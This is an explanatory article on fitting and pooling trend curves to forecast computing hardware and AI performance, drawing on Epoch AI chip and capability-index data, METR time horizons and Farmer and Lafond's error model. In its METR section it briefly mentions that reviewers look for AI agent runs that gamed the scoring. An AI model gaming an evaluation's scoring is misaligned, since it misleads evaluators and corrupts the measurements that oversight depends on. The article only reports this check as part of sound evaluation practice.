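# Forecasting computing hardware and AI performance with trend curves fitted across many series

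## What a technology trend curve is and why series are pooled

A technology trend curve is a curve that a forecaster fits to past measurements of a technology's performance or cost and then extends into the future. The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore proposed that the density of integrated circuits doubles every year, and in 1975 he revised that to every two years. Researchers have since drawn such curves for disk drives, solar modules, batteries and DNA sequencing, and more recently for AI systems. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) call this method trend extrapolation and note that its success depends on picking a suitable curve.

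A forecaster usually has too little data, with only five to forty yearly measurements of a technology from which to predict its level ten years ahead. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for dozens of technologies, many with only 15 or 20 points. AI records are short for a different reason. A benchmark (a standard test for AI models) covers a limited range of difficulty, so the best models soon score near the top and the series stops being useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by placing many benchmarks on one scale, and suggests extrapolating that scale to forecast individual tests that have few results. More generally, forecasters compensate for short records by pooling, which means using many series to estimate or test a forecast for one of them.

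### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

Forecasters nearly always plot performance on a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage changes cover equal vertical distances. A technology that improves by the same percentage every year then appears as a straight line, and the whole history stays readable even when the values change enormously. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, for example, a watt of solar module capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. On an ordinary graph, the line would be close to zero by the time the price reached $19, and the remaining 23-fold fall would be barely visible.

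The slope of that line also has no units of performance, so a forecaster can compare a battery (watt-hours per kilogram) with a disk (bytes per square inch). Pooling them would make no sense otherwise. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) compared nine forecasting models on 25 technologies. They divided each series by its first-year value, took logarithms, and found that this generally lowered every method's prediction errors. Some AI measures don't need to be transformed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of the length of task that a model can complete, but fits its capability index (one score estimated from many benchmarks) without transforming it.

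The slope is the *drift*: the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the series. Three conversions follow from it.

- Yearly growth factor = e^drift
- Doubling time in years = 0.693 / drift
- Growth factor over n years = e^(n × drift)

| Drift per year | Growth in one year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 11% | 6.9 years | 2.7-fold |
| 0.347 | 41% | 24 months | 32-fold |
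| 0.462 | 59% | 18 months | about 100-fold |
| 0.693 | 100% | 12 months | about 1,000-fold |

The last three rows are all popular versions of Moore's law. As Sood and colleagues point out, doubling every 12 months gives a thousandfold gain in a decade, while doubling every 18 months gives only a hundredfold gain, so "Moore's law" with no stated rate is too vague to be much use as a forecast.

When a technology is measured by its cost, improvement means a negative drift. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 for the cost of a transistor, which means that the cost falls by about 39% a year or, equivalently, that a dollar buys about 65% more transistors each year.

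### Three ways to estimate one drift

The simplest estimate of drift is the average of the yearly changes. Those changes add up to the difference between the first and last points, so only those two points affect the estimate, as Farmer and Lafond observe. An unusual value at either end therefore changes the slope of the whole forecast.

Suppose a series has six yearly points, which give five yearly changes. The changes average 0.60, and their standard deviation around that average, the *volatility*, is 0.30. These numbers are invented, but they are close to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for hard disk drives, 0.58 and 0.32. The standard error of the drift is 0.30/√5, or about 0.13, so the true drift could plausibly be 0.45 or 0.75. Over ten years, the first would produce 90-fold growth and the second 1,800-fold. Now suppose the forecaster also has records of similar technologies. Their drifts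 average 0.40, and the true drifts differ from one technology to another by about 0.10.

With *no pooling*, the forecaster ignores the other records and keeps 0.60. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) call this the local approach in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*. *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions* (2023) defines *full pooling* (many authors write "complete pooling") as treating all the data as if they came from a single source. The forecaster then uses 0.40 for every record.

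*Partial pooling* sits between the two and rests on a model with two levels. Each technology has its own true drift, which the model treats as a draw from a distribution common to the group; the yearly changes then scatter around that true drift. The best estimate is a weighted average of the series' own drift and the group's:

weight on own drift = spread² / (spread² + volatility²/n)

Here the spread is how much true drifts differ between series, and n is the number of yearly changes. In the example, that gives 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.018), or about 0.36, so the estimate is 0.40 + 0.36 × 0.20, or about 0.47.

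| Approach | Drift | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.60 | 14 months | about 400-fold |
| Partial pooling | 0.47 | 18 months | about 110-fold |
| Full pooling | 0.40 | 21 months | about 55-fold |

A difference in drift that looks minor in the second column becomes a factor of seven in the last.

The formula includes the other two approaches as limiting cases. If the spread is zero, the series gets a weight of zero and the result is full pooling. *Hierarchical models*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, illustrates this with radon measurements from different counties. If the spread is very large, the group adds no information and the estimate depends only on the series' own data. More data also increase the series' weight. With forty yearly changes instead of five, the same series would get a weight of 0.82 and an estimate of 0.56.

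### When pooling helps, and when it misleads

Most direct tests of pooling come from outside technology forecasting. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) compared the three approaches on data from seven tools. Total squared error was 0.234 with no pooling, 0.187 with full pooling and 0.176 with partial pooling. Most of the gain came from pooling at all, and full pooling was a little better than partial on a couple of the tools. The benefit is largest where a series is very short. *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series* (2014) took 24 related series and hid all but four observations in 20 of them. Models fitted separately to the shortened series could forecast little more than a flat line, whereas a joint model applied the seasonal patterns of the four complete series to the shortened ones and forecast far better.

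The evidence for technology itself is thinner. Sood and colleagues fitted several standard growth curves separately to each technology and jointly to all of them, and report that the separate fits were generally worse at predicting five held-out years. The article omits the figures for the separate fits, so it doesn't show how much joint fitting improved the predictions.

How well pooling works depends on the group. *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series* (2026), which pools long economic series to help short ones, warns that pooling pulls the estimate towards the wrong value if the series differ strongly. This would happen if the five yearly changes in the worked example were pooled with industrial chemicals, whose costs in Farmer and Lafond's data mostly fell by a few per cent to a little over 10% a year. With a group average of 0.07 and a spread of 0.03, the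 series' own data get a weight of only about 0.05, and the ten-year forecast drops from 400-fold to less than threefold. A careful forecaster would notice this mismatch, because a drift of 0.60 is almost four standard deviations from what such a group would suggest, but a milder mismatch would not stand out in this way.

*Forecasting Related Time Series* counts series as related if they follow similar processes or if they are statistically dependent. A group of dependent series can contain less evidence than the same number of independent series. Twenty chip series that all rose in the same boom, for example, are closer to one observation of the boom than to twenty observations of how chips improve.

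### Pooling the errors instead of the curves

Up to this point the thing pooled has been a parameter of the curve, the drift. Farmer and Lafond do something else. They give each technology its own drift and volatility, estimated from its own data alone, and pool the record of forecast errors. They made thousands of forecasts from past dates for 53 technologies and divided each error by the volatility of its series, so that errors from a calm series and a wild one became comparable. The combined record showed how errors grow with the forecast lead, the number of years ahead that a forecast reaches. (They do share one parameter across all technologies, for how far one year's shock carries over into the next, because the series are too short to estimate it one by one.)

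In the worked example, this kind of pooling would leave the central forecast at 400-fold but change the width of the band around it. A forecaster can also use both kinds of pooling. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, uses regularities across 120 historical growth records, mostly of how technologies spread, to forecast a new one, and then checks the resulting probabilities against past cases.

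Some methods add *covariates*, measured quantities other than the date that help to predict performance, such as cumulative production, investment, or the computing power used to train an AI model. Covariates are appealing because the passage of time does not itself improve a technology. But a forecaster who uses a covariate has to forecast it too, and each one adds a coefficient that is hard to estimate from a short series. When Sood and colleagues added covariates such as the number of competing technologies to their jointly fitted curves, the median error fell by a third for the exponential curve but doubled for the Bass curve, an S-shaped curve from research on how new products spread.

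### Why a good fit is not enough

Curves that fit past data equally well can give very different forecasts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong with data up to December 2025, fitted four different curves to these results. The fits were practically equal in quality, but three of the curves eventually reach tasks that take a human a month, while the fourth, which levels off, almost never does. One of the scores used to compare the curves measured how well each recovered observations that were hidden one at a time. This score did not separate the curves either, because a hidden point with visible neighbours on both sides tests how well a curve fills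 gaps, not how well it forecasts.

A curve that fits past data much better than the alternatives can also mislead. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) found that, within its model of the same METR data, an S-shaped curve had by far the lowest error on past results, and that curve projected a plateau soon. The paper cautions that its model has more parameters than METR's exponential, and extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to existing data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* has since put that projection first in a list of growth curves that people expected to flatten too soon.

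The better test is a *hindcast*, a forecast made using only the data available at some past date and then compared with what happened. Farmer and Lafond start from a past year, fit the drift to the five most recent changes, forecast every later year in the record, note the errors, and repeat from the next year. A series of 20 points yields 105 forecasts this way. These overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 105 independent forecasts would. Long series also carry far more weight than short ones. A subtler weakness is that Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the full record showed no statistically significant improvement, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

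Hindcasts can also check a *distributional forecast*, which gives probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of one number. For instance, Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price of solar modules in 2030 would be at or above the 2013 price. If a method's 90% ranges are well calibrated, about nine in ten hindcast outcomes should fall inside them.

For the partially pooled series above, with independent yearly shocks that accumulate, the 90% range for growth over ten years is about 14-fold to about 860-fold. Without pooling, it is 27-fold to 6,000-fold. Pooling narrows the range considerably, but it is still wide, mostly because more data on other technologies can't remove the uncertainty from shocks in the next ten years.

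The right width and centre for the forecast range depend on how progress behaves, and there are five main views on this. The first is that progress is exponential, with a constant average rate and random shocks around it. The second is that it follows an S-curve and levels off towards a ceiling. The third is that it comes in sudden steps at irregular intervals. The fourth is that its average rate rises over time. The fifth is that progress depends on effort, and the date predicts performance only because production, investment and research have tended to grow over time.

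## The hardware and AI data that are fitted

To choose between these views, a forecaster needs long records that measure the same thing throughout. Computing hardware has a few, some of which go back more than a century. AI had none until researchers built them from test results, and several of the choices they made affect the slope of the trend.

### Hardware records

Farmer and Lafond took most of their 66 series from the Performance Curve Database, a public archive compiled by researchers at the Santa Fe Institute. Each entry gives the yearly unit price of a product, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity, and often the quantity produced. With both figures, researchers can test whether cost follows the date or cumulative production. Only a few of the series concern computing, including transistors, memory chips and hard disk drives. Most of the rest are chemicals and energy technologies,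 and many of the chemical records stop in the early 1970s. The archive is therefore more useful for learning how forecast errors grow than for estimating a group drift to apply to a new chip. It is also not a random sample, because people rarely track failed products for decades.

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2006), Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee tracked three functions, storing, moving and processing information, instead of individual products. They built a record of more than a hundred years for each. They measured storage by the amount of information that fits in a given volume and the amount a dollar buys, and processing by calculations per second and calculations per second per dollar. Their processing series runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to microprocessors, whereas a record of any one device would cover a few decades at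 most. They found that each function improved more or less continuously while the leading device changed several times. However, the early data points are sparse, and a calculation on an adding machine is only loosely comparable to one on a microprocessor.

For the chips that train and run AI models, the fullest data come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a catalogue of over 180 AI accelerators (chips designed for the arithmetic that AI models need) and a database of estimated quarterly sales. In 2026 Epoch AI combined sales and prices for 24 chips to estimate price-performance, the computing performance that one dollar of hardware buys, for each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

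price-performance in a quarter = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

A chip that accounts for half of the quarter's spending gets half the weight. Epoch measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Without the number of bits, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could look like a doubling of speed.

The averages below are calculated from Epoch's quarterly figures, in constant dollars. A value of 1 is what a dollar bought in 2025 when spent on an H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. Blackwell is Nvidia's next generation of chips after the H100.

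| Quarter | Average price-performance | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2024, second | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024, fourth | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025, second | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.33 | 79% |

Epoch's fitted trend for price-performance is 49% growth a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which price-performance roughly doubled each year. Almost all of the gain came from buyers moving to newer chips. A dollar spent on an H100 bought only about 25% more performance at the end of the period than at the start.

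Because the series is so uneven, the estimated drift depends a good deal on the method. Epoch fits a line through all twelve quarters and gets about 49% a year, while using only the first and last points gives about 40%. Over a decade, those rates produce 54-fold and 29-fold growth. Epoch's interval reflects the scatter within these twelve quarters, which contain little more than one change of chip generation, so it can't account for how much generations differ. A longer comparison, though of just two chips, gives some support to the higher rate. By Epoch's estimate, Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which is also about 49% a year.

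The prices are also not measured the same way for every company. Nvidia sells its chips to outside customers at a high margin, while Google and Amazon have in the past mostly used their own chips or rented them out. Epoch therefore counts Nvidia's chips at their selling price and Google's and Amazon's at roughly what those companies pay manufacturers. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips appear to offer more performance per dollar than an outside buyer would get. If their share of spending rises, average performance per dollar will rise even if no chip improves.

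### How the choice of measure changes the trend

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor predictor of how fast AI chips do some kinds of work. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic units often sit idle while the data arrive. Large models also need several chips, which have to exchange results. An older Epoch study, reposted by the electronics site ALLPCB, found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, doubled every 4.1 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 20-fold in ten years and bandwidth about fivefold.

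Epoch now has a separate measure for inference, the running of a trained model. Li (2026) introduced this Inference Performance Index in November 2026 in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic speed, and its unit is the performance of one GB300. A week later, Li applied it to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. They correspond to doubling times of about five and nine months for largely the same hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) likewise say in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed does. The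 faster series is suited to forecasting how many AI agents the world can run, but not to estimating how much arithmetic is available to train a model.

Even inference has no single speed to measure. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests running at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens (word fragments) a second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 a second, or 161 for each user. The first total is 61 times the second, on the same type of machine, so a performance series that mixed the two conditions would show a large change without any improvement in hardware.

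Prices of AI services raise the same difficulty. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares several ways of measuring how fast they fall. Tracking each model's own price over time, as statistical agencies do for software, gave a drift of −0.10 a year, a fall of about 10%. Adjusting for the quality of the models on sale gave −0.73, or about 52%. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more tokens. The first two figures differ for the same reason as the figures for the H100 and the average dollar. Most improvement arrives in new products, so tracking an old product misses it.

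### Why a single benchmark makes a short series

Zhu had to estimate quality from benchmark scores to adjust for it, but no single benchmark covers a wide enough range of ability. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the typical benchmark saturates within one to three years. Before that, it is often too hard to register any progress. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, GPT-2 was far more capable than the first GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

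Benchmark scores gradually become less informative as they near the top of the scale. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified model of the hardest FrontierMath problems. A score of 50% locates an AI model on Epoch's capability scale to within about 0.75 points either way, while a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of about 4 points. The benchmark would still be in use and its scores still rising, but each new score would be about five times less precise as a measure of capability.

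### Linking benchmarks that different models took

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, overcomes this with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, α, for how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score is a logistic function of the difference:

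score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the expected score is 73% for a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty and 95% for a model three units above it.

To see how the links work, suppose models P and R have never taken the same test, but model Q has taken both P's test and R's. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the difficulty of test X is set at zero.

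| Model | Score on test X | Score on test Y | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | none | 1.0 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2.0 |
| R | none | 50% | 3.0 |

P scores 73% on X, which puts its capability at 1.0, and Q scores 88%, which puts its capability at 2.0. Q scores 27% on Y, so Y's difficulty is one unit above Q's capability, at 3.0. R scores 50% on Y, so its capability equals Y's difficulty, 3.0. R is therefore two units ahead of P. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table, about 95% for R on X and about 12% for P on Y.

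The comparison between P and R depends entirely on Q. If Q had scored 92% on X instead of 88%, R's estimated capability would be 3.4. Real data contain many overlapping models, so no single result matters this much. The paper has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It leaves out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

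Scores alone don't determine the scale of the capabilities and difficulties. Adding five to every capability and difficulty would leave their differences, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Doubling them all while halving the slopes would also give the same predictions. The paper fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. Capabilities can then be roughly interpreted through expected WinoGrande scores, which are 83% for GPT-4 (capability 1.60) and 93% for GPT-5 (capability 2.65).

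This also explains why Epoch doesn't take logarithms of its capability scores. The scale already behaves like a logarithm, because one more unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever the model's starting capability. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, yet the best models' capabilities rise roughly linearly over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is close to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

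Describing a model by one number is the method's biggest simplification. Anthropic's Claude models do better than that number predicts on a coding benchmark, and several do worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The difficulties of the newest benchmarks are also uncertain because few models have done well on them so far. According to the paper, the fit probably makes these benchmarks look harder than they are.

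### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which according to Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks. Its units differ from the paper's because Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

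To explain the method, Epoch AI compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
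| ECI points from a score of 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models well when their ability is near its difficulty, but it is of little use outside that narrow range. WeirdML covers a range nearly three times as wide but separates models less sharply. A long series needs some broad benchmarks like WeirdML, or many narrow ones like ARC-AGI at staggered difficulties.

Epoch changed how it fits the index in November 2026, aiming for better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison between models (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The logistic formula is unchanged. The earlier least-squares fit produced one best value for each model, and any error bar needed a separate calculation. The Bayesian version produces a joint probability distribution over all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Epoch now publishes the mean for each model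 with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, so every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

The new version also treats errors differently from least squares, which counts a miss of two percentage points equally at any score. Epoch now estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark and assumes that noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. If a benchmark's typical error is 10 points around a score of 50%, the assumed error is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. High scores can therefore carry more weight than before. Epoch estimates slopes and noise levels with partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for benchmarks with few results towards those for the other benchmarks.

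*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises how Epoch treats high scores. The distribution that Epoch uses for scores can't produce exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. The choice of cut-off matters because 99.9% lies 2.3 units beyond 99% on the logistic scale, about as far as 50% is from 91%. Epoch limits the effect by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so no model's position rests on near-perfect results alone.

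Because Epoch fits all the data jointly, a new benchmark can also change the scores of old models that nobody has retested. This complicates hindcasts, because someone who hides the recent models in today's index is still using scores for the older ones that later results helped to estimate.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how METR calculates a time horizon:

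1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring.
3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
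4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The formula has the same shape as the benchmark model, with logarithms of time in place of capability and difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log H − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. For example, with logarithms to base 2, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. These percentages are averages across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another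 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR first estimated the time horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that models had nearly saturated the larger set, and from May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

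The current version dates from November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that their time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

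| METR estimate | Period of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (history) | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These rows differ in tasks as well as period, so the table makes a change of pace look easier to measure than it is. Still, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that both METR's series and the ECI steepened in 2024. The January figures also predate METR's revision of its measurements, which followed its discovery in March 2026 of a mistake in its curve fitting.

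### Objections to the AI series

METR's revision of its task set shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR regards the new set as better, but acknowledges that it had no strict rule for selecting tasks and that the two sets probably measure slightly different things. Human times are another weak point, since METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

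Uncertainty in the human times affects the level of the trend much more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and no variation moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. The horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual workers would change them by a factor of 2.3. The slope is less affected because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount moves the line up or down without changing its slope. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest workers, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

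All of those tests use METR's kind of task. METR answers the objection that software is a special case by saying it found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with very different absolute horizons. A forecaster can therefore trust the growth rate more than the claim that AI can do "two-hour tasks", which holds only for tasks like those in the set.

One commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* preferred time horizons because a two-hour task means something by itself, whereas a benchmark score only allows comparisons. Epoch AI agrees that an ECI value means nothing in isolation, but says that differences between values are meaningful, and that at the index's launch a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this kind of conversion by fitting it on about 60% of the models that both methods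 covered and checking it on the others. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, against a median of 62% for single benchmarks. The 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because any two measures that rise over the same years will be correlated.

Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model that improved at a constant rate would move quickly through the first range and then appear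 to slow down.

An uneven scale has little effect on rankings but can badly distort trends. Zhu repeated the price calculation without the benchmarks flagged for contamination, whose answers models may have seen during training. The ranking of models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49, when the whole quality-adjusted decline was 0.73. The trend moved because it depends on the spacing between models, which had changed. Zhu's scale is not the ECI, but it comes from the same kind of statistical model, so a sensible ranking is weak evidence that the ECI's slope is right.

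Some critics would drop the single number. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits capability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests. This is more realistic, but it means estimating more from the same sparse data. Four of its ten runs converged on a different solution, which moved the predicted dates for AI to match various groups of people by a few months to years.

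The choice of tests is a harder problem, because researchers tend to adopt a benchmark once models have begun to improve on it. If every model scores zero, there is no trend to plot and little reason to keep running the test. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are widely used and unsaturated, since a score near zero or 100% gives little information about capability. The index therefore measures progress mainly on problems that AI can already partly solve. Developers can also train towards well-known benchmarks or report only flattering results. Epoch replies that it runs its own evaluations and uses independent leaderboards, which publish results whatever the outcome. It also said in the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it keeps old, saturated benchmarks in the index. These measures reduce the selective reporting of scores, but the old benchmarks, like the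 new ones, tended to become popular once models had begun to improve on them.

METR's series has a similar bias towards work that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is also easiest to apply to such work, so the series measures AI where training is most effective. METR has found that agents' success drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. In its November update, METR tried to address this bias by adding tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that one task required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such a result is evidence of the present level of AI, but it can't contribute to a growth rate until some model succeeds.

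## The view that progress is a steady exponential with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond turned the first and simplest of the five views into a testable model. If the view is right, a short formula gives the typical size of the forecast error at each forecast horizon, and hindcasts can show whether real errors match it. Farmer and Lafond offer the model as a benchmark for methods that use more information, such as production or research spending, rather than as the best possible forecasting method.

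### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

The usual way to fit a trend is to regress the logarithm of cost on the date:

log cost in year t = starting level + drift × t + shock in year t

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

log cost in year t = log cost in year t − 1 + drift + shock in year t

Both equations describe the same exponential when there are no shocks, but they differ in how long a shock lasts. Suppose a technology has a drift of −0.50, and a shortage leaves this year's cost 35% above the trend line, a shock of 0.30 in logarithms. The regression treats the shock as a one-off, so its forecast for next year returns to the old line. The random walk forecasts the usual 39% yearly fall from the latest cost, so its forecasts for all later years are 35% above the old line.

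The choice matters most for forecasts many years ahead. Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.24 and the forecaster knows the drift exactly. In the regression, only the final year's shock affects the final year's cost, so the 95% range is a factor of about 1.6 either way, whether the forecast is for one year ahead or ten. In the random walk, the shocks add up over the ten years. They partly cancel because they are independent, so their total has a standard deviation of √10 × 0.24, or 0.76, and the 95% range is a factor of about 4.4 either way.

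Most cost records are too short for the standard statistical tests of whether shocks last, so Farmer and Lafond rely mainly on forecasting results. They report that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues made a similar choice in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), which relates costs to cumulative production. Their tests generally favoured a model of yearly changes, in which shocks accumulate, over a model of levels.

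### How the forecast error grows

The forecast lead is τ, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The forecast error then follows in three steps.

1. The forecast is the latest log cost plus τ × the estimated drift.
2. The outcome is the latest log cost plus τ × the true drift, plus the sum of the next τ shocks.
3. The error is the difference: τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks.

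Each future shock has a variance of volatility², so τ independent shocks have a variance of τ × volatility². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, which gives it a variance of volatility²/m. The error in the drift applies to each year of the forecast, which multiplies it by τ and its variance by τ². Past shocks determine the first part of the error and future shocks the second, so the two parts are independent and their variances add. Dividing by volatility² puts all technologies on one scale:

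normalised squared error = τ + τ²/m

The first term is unavoidable, since even a forecaster who knew the true drift could not foresee the shocks. The second comes from misestimating the drift, and it shrinks with more past data.

| Forecast lead | Future shocks (τ) | Misjudged drift, m = 5 (τ²/5) | Total, m = 5 | Total, m = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.7 |
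| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 30 | 12.7 |
| 20 years | 20 | 80 | 100 | 30.8 |

Random shocks and a misjudged drift contribute equally to the forecast error when the lead equals the number of past changes. With five past annual changes, the misjudged drift contributes more to the error of any forecast beyond five years.

The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility. If five past changes happen to be unusually similar, the estimate will be too low, and an ordinary forecast error will look unusually large. Errors divided by the estimated volatility therefore follow a Student t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, especially when the number of past changes, m, is small. A normal 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, while the Student t range extends 2.78 with five past changes and 2.03 with 37. The average normalised squared error also grows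 by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes and 1.06 for 37.

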